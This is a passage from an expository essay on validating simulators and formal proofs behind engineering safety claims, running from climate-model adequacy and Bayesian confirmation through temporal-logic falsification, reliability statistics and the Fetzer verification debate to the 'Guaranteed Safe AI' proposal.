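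The two sides agree about where the difficulty lies. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, which discusses simulations in solid mechanics and heat transfer, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that people can check with high confidence whether a program solves its equations correctly. They regard validating the mathematical model as the major bottleneck.

Scientists usually already know that some of a model's assumptions are false, such as the assumption that a car is a single sliding block, so there is little point in asking whether data confirm the model as a whole. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), Parker argued that a good fit may instead confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A talk abstract, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), gives an example. Researchers gave some recent climate models less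 weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

In her 2020 article, Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if users of a given kind, applying it in a given way and in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise above hazardous levels within 48 hours. Safety claims about a product need the second kind of adequacy, because one correct prediction may be luck. This kind also depends on the users and their methods, so a model that is fairly accurate in itself may still fail in practice if it amplifies common errors in the starting data.

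But "very likely to succeed in this type of use" is a claim about future occasions, so it is itself a claim about an open system. Sometimes scientists can test it directly, for example by comparing a wind farm's predicted and actual output on a random sample of days. But directly testing a model of how radioactive material spreads after a breach at a nuclear reactor would mean waiting for a breach. Scientists can test the model on other materials in other places, but Parker notes that good results may provide only weak support if the terrain there is simpler than around the reactor.

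The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks that, for climate models, such claims are too hard to establish. He would ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is just another purpose, and an easier one to achieve. She concedes that evaluators may sometimes be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for anything they currently care about. Using the best model available does not solve this problem. In *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?* (2009), the statistician Leonard Smith writes that it is difficult to justify the claim that numbers from "the best available model" are always of value.

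Another difficulty is that the people who make something may not know what it will be used for. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when one group generates data and another uses them. A company that sells a general driving simulator may face a similar problem, since it cannot test the simulator for uses it doesn't know about.

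### How much three matches are worth

Probability theory can put a number on partial confirmation. Let A be the hypothesis that a simulator is adequate for a stated purpose, and let M be a match between one of its predictions and a real test. By Bayes' theorem, a match multiplies the odds on A by the likelihood ratio

P(M | A) / P(M | not A),

which is the probability of a match if the simulator is adequate, divided by the probability of a match if it is not.

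Suppose the probability of A is 0.5 before any tests, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that an adequate simulator would match 95% of the time, missing the rest because of measurement errors and bad luck. If an inadequate simulator would match only 30% of the time, each independent match multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. After three matches the odds are about 32 to 1, and the probability of A is about 0.97. If calibration makes an inadequate simulator match 90% of the time, each match multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and after three matches the probability is about 0.54.

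| Chance that an inadequate simulator matches | After 1 match | After 2 matches | After 3 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

If an inadequate simulator matched 90% of the time, it would take 64 matches to reach 0.97. The probability doesn't reach 1 in any of these cases, because that would require an inadequate simulator to have no chance of matching. One failure can undo much of the gain. In the 30% case, an adequate simulator fails a test 5% of the time and an inadequate one 70% of the time, so a failure after three matches divides the odds by 14 and lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.69.

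The calculation requires the matches to be independent. Three runs on one dry track on the same afternoon may provide little more evidence than one run, because an inadequate simulator that matches the first will probably match the others as well. This is a good reason to vary the tests. Oreskes and colleagues criticise the Yucca Mountain group for arguing that it wastes resources to test a model outside the conditions relevant to the regulations. They reply that success in varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model, and that failure helps to show where the model stops being adequate.

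### Calibration and independent tests

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits the data. Hydrologists who hold back half their data for a later comparison usually find that the model fits that half badly, and they adjust the model again. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that the second comparison is therefore more calibration, and they call the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy".

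Some scientists go further and say that data used to tune a model can never also support it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, show that this does not follow from Bayes' theorem. In the brakes example, suppose the measured stopping distances are 7.1 m from 7 m/s and 21.3 m from 14 m/s. One model has a fixed delay of 0.5 s, another has no delay, and the modeller can adjust only μ in each. The model with the delay fits both measurements when μ = 0.7. No value of μ makes the other model fit both, because its stopping distance quadruples when the speed doubles, while the measured distance only triples. The measurements used to set μ therefore also favour the model with the delay.

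Steele and Werndl find this pattern in a 2002 climate study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who used the same past temperatures to estimate how strongly airborne particles cool the climate and to show that models with both natural and human influences fit better than models with human influences alone.

Calibration makes a match between model and data weaker evidence when the modeller could have tuned an inadequate model to fit equally well. With a single measured distance, for example, a modeller can always find a value of μ that makes the no-delay model fit. Passing a new test with the parameters fixed in advance is stronger evidence, because an inadequate model has a real chance of failing it. Modellers lose this advantage if they retune after every failure and report only the final fit.

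The probability that an inadequate simulator would match is the hardest number to estimate. "Inadequate" covers every way the simulator could be wrong, including ways nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl use the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that none of the models under consideration is right, and ask how anyone can estimate the probability of a match under a hypothesis nobody can state. If the modellers can defend only a range from 30% to 90%, the probability that the simulator is adequate after three matches could be anywhere from 54% to 97%.

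Past data may also be irrelevant to the conditions of interest. If a simulator's accuracy in tested conditions is independent of its accuracy in new ones, it is equally likely to match the past data whether or not it is adequate in the new conditions. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that the simulator is adequate there stays at 0.5 however many tests it passes. Steele and Werndl report that climate scientists disagree about how far this applies to predictions of the distant future. Testing a car on dry asphalt provides some evidence about the brakes' delay on ice but almost none about the ice's grip.

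### Simulators behind safety claims

The argument rules out the claim that a simulator is true of the world, and that a system which was safe in the simulator must therefore be safe in the world. It doesn't rule out a limited claim with a stated error. If a simulator predicts that a car stops after 15.7 m, and good evidence indicates that its error on dry, level roads is almost never more than 1 m, then the car will almost certainly stop within 20 m on such roads, even though the simulator may be wrong about many other things. The same evidence would not support the claim that the car stops within 16 m, because that leaves a margin of only 0.3 m and the error could be larger.

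Oreskes and colleagues say that where public safety is at stake, modellers must show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends. For a safety claim, this means specifying the purpose and conditions, saying how much they tuned the model before each test, and explaining why the results should carry over to untested conditions. A good fit to past data is not enough to show that they will, as the record of groundwater predictions illustrates.

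A simulated failure needs less support than a simulated success. If the car hits the obstacle in the simulator, engineers have reason to investigate the brakes unless someone has a good reason to rule that outcome out. But they learn very little about whether the car is safe from a simulation that shows only that stopping in time is a real possibility.

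## What simulation runs can show about a specification

A single simulation run can refute a claim about all runs. For example, the claim that a simulated car never reaches an obstacle is false if the car reaches it in one run. Runs in which the car stays clear do not prove the claim, because it may still reach the obstacle at an untried combination of speed and friction. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) notes that it is undecidable whether a system of software and physical parts satisfies a specification, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. Where a proof or an exhaustive search is impractical, testers can only keep looking for a violation.

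This asymmetry holds for safety properties, which state that some bad event never happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts them with liveness properties, which state that some good event eventually happens. No finite trace refutes "the car eventually stops", since the car might stop after the trace ends. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline, because one run can refute "the car stops within ten seconds".

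Neither a simulated crash nor a clean run is enough to show what would happen in the world. A simulated crash may be an artefact of the program. Suppose the toy brake simulator moves the car before it lowers the speed, uses steps of 0.1 s and has no braking delay. At μ = 0.51 the car then travels 20.3 m and hits the obstacle, although by the exact formula it would stop after 19.6 m, short of the obstacle. The simulator may also leave out whatever causes a real accident, so a clean run does not rule one out. These limits matter because simulators are widely used. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that most studies that test whole driving systems use them, since real tests are expensive. Engineers can check a simulated failure by re-running it on a test track, as researchers have done with a pedestrian scenario.

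### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for simulated runs that violate a specification. It starts with a specification in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Signal temporal logic, which engineers often use for physical systems, has an operator G for "at every moment" and an operator F for "at some moment". If x is the car's position in metres, the formula

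G₀₋₁₀ (x < 20)

means that the car stays short of the obstacle throughout the first ten seconds.

Each trace then gets a robustness value, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. At a single moment, the value of "x < 20" is 20 − x. G takes the lowest value over the interval and F takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. For the braking formula, the robustness value is therefore 20 minus the furthest position the car reaches. A car that stops after 15.7 m scores 4.3.

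The search program then looks for speeds and friction coefficients that lower this number. Suppose the speed can be anything from 5 to 14 m/s and μ anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with the usual 0.1 s delay before braking. A short search might go like this:

| Run | Speed (m/s) | μ | Stops after (m) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.8 | 13.9 | 6.1 |
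| 4 | 14 | 0.6 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.5 | 21.4 | −1.4 |

Run 3 moves the value further from a violation, so the program tries less friction and finds a violation two runs later. About one in 400 permitted combinations violates the formula, so a program that picked them at random would need about 400 runs on average to find one.

The braking example is easy because the value falls steadily as the speed rises and the friction drops. In a realistic simulator, the value may fall, rise and fall again, and a program that only moves to lower values can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. Corso and colleagues describe several remedies, including simulated annealing, in which the program sometimes accepts a run with a higher value so that it can escape the dip and explore elsewhere.

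*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares several search methods on standard test cases. In one case, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search program chooses seven values for the accelerator and three for the brake, at different times. The comparison uses results from a competition described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK, a program that learns a simpler model of the system and searches that, found one on every attempt, after 4.8 simulations on average. A language model given the task and the names of the signals found one on the first simulation every time. One way to violate the limit is to hold the accelerator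 down and never brake.

No method was best on every specification. On a specification about gear changes, random sampling found a violation in three attempts out of ten and the language model in none, though the language model had only 100 simulations per attempt. On a specification for a steam condenser, FReaK found a violation in every attempt, while the other two methods never did. A search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

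The robustness value can also fail to guide the search. Suppose an engineer adds the clause "at some moment the speed is below 0.1 m/s". Once the car has stopped, this clause scores 0.1, and since "and" takes the lower value, the whole formula scores 0.1 whether the car stops 15 m or 1 m short of the obstacle. The search program then can't use the score to move toward a collision. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the variables as one remedy, but this requires knowing each variable's range.

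Taking the lowest value also hides information. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) gives an example in which a car exceeds both an engine-speed limit and a road-speed limit. The standard value reflects only the engine speed, because that violation is numerically larger, so an engineer who looked only at that value would not learn that the car was also going too fast.

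### How much a clean sample is worth

To draw a statistical conclusion from clean runs, engineers have to choose the cases at random. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen run violates the specification. The probability that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

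p ≈ 3/N.

After N runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs would be less than 5%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it would require about 1.8 million runs to reach the same conclusion, so the 3/N bound is more useful when no run has failed.

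The bound does not apply to a guided search, because the program chooses each run based on earlier results. It also does not apply to 3,000 copies of one run. Even random runs can miss an obvious failure and still give a low bound. The 15,000 random simulations of the automatic transmission give a bound of one in 5,000. This bound is sound for randomly chosen pedal positions, but it would be a poor estimate for drivers, who often hold the accelerator down.

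### Ultra-high reliability

Regulators and manufacturers sometimes require failure rates far below one in 5,000. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the same calculation, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable for each critical system because an aircraft has many of them.

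Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. On their Bayesian analysis, the observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the program surviving a further t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ failure-free hours first. Someone with strong prior evidence could reach that conclusion sooner, but nearly all their confidence would then come from the prior evidence.

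In the same year, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate of the failure rate.

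Both papers then examine shortcuts that people had proposed. One is to find and repair faults until the trend in the failure rate predicts that the program is good enough. But frequent faults appear early and rare ones remain, so progress slows. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extend the trend for another program and find that the last fault they would need to remove would take some 340,000 years to appear. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so failure-free runs from before the repair are no longer direct evidence about the repaired version.

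Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Measuring how often two very good versions fail together runs into the original problem, since those joint failures must also be extremely rare.

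A good record of past projects helps less than one might expect, because even ten successes out of ten don't make the next one nearly certain. If we had no opinion about a development method before those ten projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives an 11/12 chance that it will succeed next time.

These arguments concern what people can demonstrate before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable products exist, and that statistics from many copies in use can eventually show their reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

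### Why faster simulation does not remove the limit

A simulator can run faster than real time, and many copies can run at once. With 1,000 computers, each simulating 1,000 hours of driving per hour, 3 × 10⁹ simulated hours would take about four months. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could work for systems that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They saw little hope for flight control, where the computer handles ten or more inputs per second and someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. Enough computing power could in principle overcome the first obstacle, the high input rate.

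More simulation runs would lower the bound on the failure rate only for the conditions they sample. Suppose that, after the search found a violation at 14 m/s, the engineers limit the car to 13 m/s. It now stops within 18.5 m whenever μ is at least 0.5. They draw μ at random from 0.5 to 0.9, complete a billion runs without a violation and obtain an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ on the failure rate per emergency stop. On ice, with μ = 0.1, the same car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s. If one real emergency stop in 1,000 happens on ice, the real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, more than 300,000 times the bound.

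Littlewood and Strigini state explicitly that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. The same operating system may fail much more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

Once engineers know about ice, they can use importance sampling, which means making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. They might put ice in half of the runs instead of one in 1,000, and count each failure on ice as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 500 of 1,000 runs are on ice and all 500 fail, the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 1,000. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of containing no ice.

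This can save a great many runs, but it depends on two things that the simulator cannot supply. The correction uses the real frequency of ice, which has to come from observations of roads. The altered distribution must also, as Corso and colleagues note, give some probability to every condition in which a failure can occur. If it gives none to ice, the estimate omits failures on ice, and reweighting the other runs cannot recover them.

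### Coverage

When engineers have no probabilities for the conditions, they can measure how thoroughly the runs cover the range of possibilities. Corso and colleagues describe two measures. Dispersion is the size of the largest gap, given by the radius of the biggest ball that fits among the tested points without containing any of them. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of tested points that fall in a region and that region's share of the total volume. Both are lower when the runs are spread out evenly.

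Evenly spaced runs can miss a failure. Suppose the original car's ranges of speed (5 to 14 m/s) and μ (0.5 to 0.9) are each divided into ten equal parts, and the centre of each of the 100 resulting cells is tested. The most dangerous of these points has a speed of 13.55 m/s and μ = 0.52, and the car stops after 19.35 m. All 100 runs pass, although the car fails at 14 m/s and μ = 0.5. A finer grid would find the violation, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Testing the automatic transmission's ten pedal settings at ten levels each would take ten billion runs.

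Engineers can instead measure what share of the system's states, such as combinations of position and speed, the runs have reached. This share may never approach 100%, because many combinations may be physically unreachable. One proposal is to stop when additional runs no longer raise it much. That is a sensible way to save computing time, but the share can also level off because the search keeps trying similar inputs.

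All these measures depend on a list of variables and ranges. Runs that fill the friction range from 0.5 to 0.9 score well, and the lack of runs on ice does not lower the score because ice lies outside that range. A variable that nobody listed does not affect the score either. If all the runs used a flat road, the largest gap in the coverage becomes very wide only when an engineer adds road slope to the list.

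### Using runs to check the specification

A simulation run can show that a formal specification differs from what people want, even if the model is inaccurate. The trace only has to be an example of behaviour that a person can understand. Someone looks at it, decides whether the behaviour would be acceptable, and compares that judgement with the specification's result.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues plot a trace in which the car with the automatic transmission reaches a speed of 119.6 after 20 seconds and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. The trace satisfies the specification, with a robustness value of about 0.4, because the limit applies only to the first 20 seconds. The customer may have intended this, for instance if the limit is meant to restrict acceleration. If the customer wanted a speed limit, the formula is wrong whether or not the simulated engine is too powerful.

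The braking specification given at the start has a similar gap. It requires the car's position to stay below 20 m and its speed to fall to zero. A simulated car might stop on a hill, release its brakes and roll backwards into the vehicle behind. This trace satisfies both clauses because the speed did fall to zero at one moment. We can see this mistake without measuring a real hill. The fix is to require the car to stop and stay stopped, which in temporal logic means replacing "at some moment" with "from some moment onwards, always".

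Violations can show that a requirement is too strict. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America point out that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car among other road users, and follow this with the question "unless what?" A falsifier that controls the other vehicles will always find a crash, as will the verifier whose modelled traffic may swerve at any moment. Engineers then have to decide which collisions the car should be responsible for avoiding. They may also restrict the search. Corso and colleagues cite work that penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic rules, to find more relevant violations.

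Sometimes people know the form of a requirement but not the right number. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) describes algorithms that search for the values at which a system violates such a requirement. For "the car stops in less than d metres", the run that ended after 21.4 m rules out every d up to 21.4. The customer can then accept a longer distance or ask for a lower speed. The exact figure depends on the model, but even a rough simulation may show that the customer has to choose.

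A falsifier reports only violations, so engineers have to look at some of the successful traces too to benefit fully. They should also check that the runs tested the requirement. "Whenever the radar signals an obstacle, the car brakes" is true of any run in which the radar signals no obstacle, so even 10,000 such runs would provide no evidence that the car brakes for one. People can object only to behaviour that the trace records, so a trace of just position and speed won't help them notice that the specification has no clause about brake lights.

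## Proofs that hold only if stated assumptions about the world hold

Defenders of formal methods agree that nobody can describe a road completely, but they argue that a guarantee needs only a minimum level of grip that the real road meets, and a proof that the car stops in time on every road that meets it. Such a proof can cover roads that nobody has simulated, whereas ten thousand successful runs cover only the ten thousand roads that were tested.

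### A proof for every road with enough grip

Suppose the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.5 at every point of the road. A car of mass m kilograms travelling at no more than 14 m/s has at most ½m × 14² = 98m joules of kinetic energy. While it brakes, the road pushes back with a force of at least 0.5 × m × 9.81 newtons. If the car were still moving after 20 m, friction would have removed at least 0.5 × m × 9.81 × 20 = 98.1m joules, which is more than the car had. So the car stops within 20 m.

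The proof holds as long as the friction coefficient μ never falls below 0.5. Within that limit, the friction doesn't have to be known or constant, so the road may be dry, wet or covered in leaves, in any order. The proof also covers surfaces that nobody has thought of, if they meet the same condition.

But the proof also depends on several things that "μ is at least 0.5" does not mention:

- The road is level. If it drops 5 m in every 100, a car on a road with μ = 0.5 needs 22.2 m.
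- The brakes use all the grip the road offers. If they use only 80% of it, the car needs 25 m.
- Braking starts as soon as the car is 20 m from the obstacle. A delay of 0.1 s adds 1.4 m.
- The car really is travelling at 14 m/s or less. If the speedometer reads low and the true speed is 15 m/s, the car needs 22.9 m.
- The obstacle stands still.
- Gravity pulls at 9.81 m/s². At the equator the figure is about 9.78, so friction removes only 97.8m joules over 20 m, and the car stops 4 cm too late.

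A proof checker would not have reported any of these, because every step of the algebra is valid. Once engineers notice an assumption, they can state it or add a margin that makes it unnecessary. For example, if μ is at least 0.6, the car stops within 16.7 m on a level road, and the spare 3.3 m is enough for both the delay and the slope. The proof doesn't help them find assumptions they haven't noticed.

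### Over-approximation

An over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The model "μ is at least 0.5 and may change from one centimetre to the next" over-approximates every road with that much grip. It also allows roads that don't exist, such as one that alternates between wet leaves and dry concrete every centimetre. A proof about the model still holds for the real roads, because the model includes them.

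However, if the car hits the obstacle in some case that the model allows, that case may never occur in the real world. A detailed simulator that sets the friction coefficient to μ = 0.7 everywhere is not an over-approximation, because it excludes a real road with μ = 0.68.

An over-approximation can be true without being precise. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50. That claim is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if every truth follows from it. Ammann argues that a safety guarantee needs a sound model but not a complete one.

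The difficulty is finding a bound that is both true and useful. "μ is at least 0" is true of every road, but nobody can prove from it that the car ever stops. A higher bound supports a stronger guarantee but is more likely to be false:

| Assumed lower bound on μ | Guaranteed stopping distance from 14 m/s | Highest speed at which the car stops within 20 m | Example of a road that violates the assumption |
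|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.3 m | 16.6 m/s | Wet asphalt |
| 0.5 | 20.0 m | 14.0 m/s | Packed snow |
| 0.3 | 33.3 m | 10.8 m/s | Ice |
| 0.1 | 99.9 m | 6.3 m/s | Melting ice |

Engineers can rely on a weaker assumption if they accept worse performance. For example, a car that never exceeds 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h) can stop within 20 m on most ice. Sometimes no acceptable compromise exists, as when the model allows other traffic to swerve at any moment.

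### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A car has many parts from different suppliers, and proving everything about all of them at once is rarely practical. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove a separate statement for each part, of the form "if the surroundings do this, the part does that". One part's guarantee can then provide what another part assumes. For the braking car, the statements could be:

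- Tyres: if the tread is at least 3 mm deep and there is no ice or snow, μ is at least 0.6.
- Radar: if nothing blocks the view and the obstacle is at least 30 cm wide, the radar signals it before the gap shrinks to 20 m.
- Controller: if the radar signals an obstacle, the controller commands full braking within 0.1 s.
- Brakes: if the command arrives and the brake fluid is at working pressure, the brakes immediately use all the available grip.

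The car travels 1.4 m before it starts to brake and at most 16.7 m afterwards, so on a level road it stops within 18.1 m. The controller's assumption no longer appears in the final list, because the radar guarantees the signal. The remaining assumptions concern the tread, the weather, the view, the size of the obstacle, the fluid pressure, the slope and the speed. If the manufacturer switches to another radar that satisfies the same statement, the proofs for the other parts still hold. Ladkin's conditional specification for aircraft has the same form, with the flight crew as one of the parts.

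Parts of a system cannot always provide each other's assumptions. For example, two self-driving cars at opposite ends of a narrow bridge might each have a program that satisfies "if the other car eventually moves, this car eventually moves". Both statements are true even if neither car ever moves, so they don't show that either car crosses the bridge. A circular argument can work if it proceeds step by step through time. For example, two robots might start at a safe distance, each with a program that keeps the distance safe at the next step if the other has done so up to now. Neither robot can be the first to break the rule, so the distance always stays safe.

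### Where the doubt goes

A conditional guarantee separates the risk of failure into two parts. Let F be a failure and let A mean that every assumption is true. A failure happens either when A is true or when it is false, so

P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A) ≤ P(F and A) + P(not A).

Suppose engineers show that, if every assumption is true, the car fails in at most one emergency stop in a billion (10⁻⁹), but they think there is a 1% chance that some assumption is false. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.010000001, so their evidence shows only that the failure probability is at most about 1%. Improving the proof from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would lower this total by one part in ten million, while halving the doubt about the assumptions would almost halve it.

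The 1% is an upper limit on the failure rate. If the car still stops in time in nine out of ten cases where an assumption is false, perhaps because the road is only slightly too steep, the failure rate is about 0.1%. But the proof doesn't cover those cases, so engineers need other evidence to show how often the car stops in time.

When a proof rests on several assumptions, the chance that at least one is false is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being false. If ten assumptions each have a 0.1% chance of being false, the total is at most 1%, whether or not they are independent. To keep the total to 10⁻⁹, the chance for each would have to be around 10⁻¹⁰. Littlewood and Strigini, like Butler and Finelli, showed that nobody can establish figures like that by testing before a system enters service. The sum should also include assumptions that nobody has listed, such as the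 one about the moon at Thule, and we have no good way to calculate their share.

The meaning of the 1% also matters. If it means that one emergency stop in 100 takes place on ice, 1,000 cars that each make one emergency stop might have about ten collisions. If it instead means that the engineers see a 1% chance that the brake maker's figures are wrong for every car, there would most likely be no collisions, but there could be as many as 1,000. The bound for a single stop is the same in both cases, but a regulator might reasonably worry more about the risk of 1,000 collisions at once.

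### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The doubtful assumptions so far have concerned the car and its surroundings, but the computer that runs the controller is also a physical object. In *Program verification: the very idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that we can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause things to happen in machines. He concluded that program verification is "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee what a program will do.

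One of Fetzer's targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that purely deductive reasoning from a program's text can, in principle, establish all the consequences of executing it in any given environment. When the logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he left out the words "in any given environment". The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain, and Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle anything, because "environment" could mean either the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. He thought that Fetzer was right that the proof is impossible for the physical surroundings, and that a proof for the model is possible but only as useful as the model is accurate.

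Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that Fetzer cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on real hardware, and that researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They also pointed out that people had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware.

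Fetzer answered in the same issue that these things are physical too, so the same objection applies to them. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot be applied to physical systems, from relative verification, which can be but is inconclusive. He denied having said that verification was useless, and argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Summarizing the debate a year later, Fetzer (1990) wrote that the question is how confident we need to be, and that we cannot know how a system will perform without testing it.

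The two sides were closer than the tone of the letters suggests. Neither claimed that a proof makes a machine's behaviour certain, but they disagreed about how much doubt the physical machine adds. Barwise quotes another reply, in which Bevier and two colleagues argued that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but that the difference is too small for Fetzer's objections to matter.

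Barwise thought that people on both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and this is as true of theorems about satellites or areas. He saw no more reason to doubt a correctness proof than any other piece of applied mathematics with equally good evidence for its model. He thought the models of computers used in such proofs were better than average, because we know quite well how a program controls a machine.

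Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can ever verify a physical program. If the specification is a statement that is always true, then every program satisfies it, including programs that run on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but such a specification doesn't require the machine to do anything, so the example doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the brakes will work.

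In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, Fetzer's objection adds to W the assumption that "the computer executes the program as the programming language prescribes". Paulson (2025) lists such assumptions in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Most programmers assume that the hardware and the compiler work and that nothing overheats or melts. People who verify security systems typically assume that nobody can break the encryption. Paulson thinks somebody has to deal with each assumption, though not necessarily by formal verification. For example, a fan and a temperature sensor can deal with overheating.

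Barwise was much less optimistic about the rest of W. He distinguished program correctness, which requires a model of the computer, from system correctness, which also requires a model of the surroundings and the users. Predicting how people will use a program might require modelling what they believe about it, what they want, and whether they can use a mouse quickly and accurately. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. He thought many of the bugs in widely used programs come from situations or uses the designers didn't anticipate, and that these problems would be most serious in applications such as air traffic control.

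### Building things to fit the model

Edward Lee points out that engineers, unlike scientists, can change the thing to match the model. This helps explain why proofs have worked so well for computers. A model of a chip is accurate partly because the manufacturer throws away chips that don't match it.

Chip designers also leave room for error. In TTL, a long-established family of logic chips, a chip that outputs a 0 must keep the voltage at or below 0.4 volts, and a chip that receives it must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Noise on the wire can therefore add as much as 0.4 volts without changing the result. This is an assume-guarantee argument built into the hardware, with a margin between what one chip guarantees and what the next assumes. Someone proving that a circuit adds correctly can then reason with zeros and ones instead of exact voltages.

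The same approach can work outside chips, wherever people control the surroundings. A railway company can fence off its track, and a warehouse owner can level the floor and keep people out. On a city street, though, engineers are in the same position as scientists, because a carmaker cannot reject a street that doesn't match the model.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using conditional guarantees for powerful AI systems, arguing that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. A million miles of safe driving by an autonomous car is good evidence only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

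Their proposal has three components. An environment model, which they call a world model, describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces, relative to the model, either a proof that the AI satisfies the specification or a bound on the probability that it does not. These components correspond fairly closely to W, R and ⊢. Their definition requires the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible.

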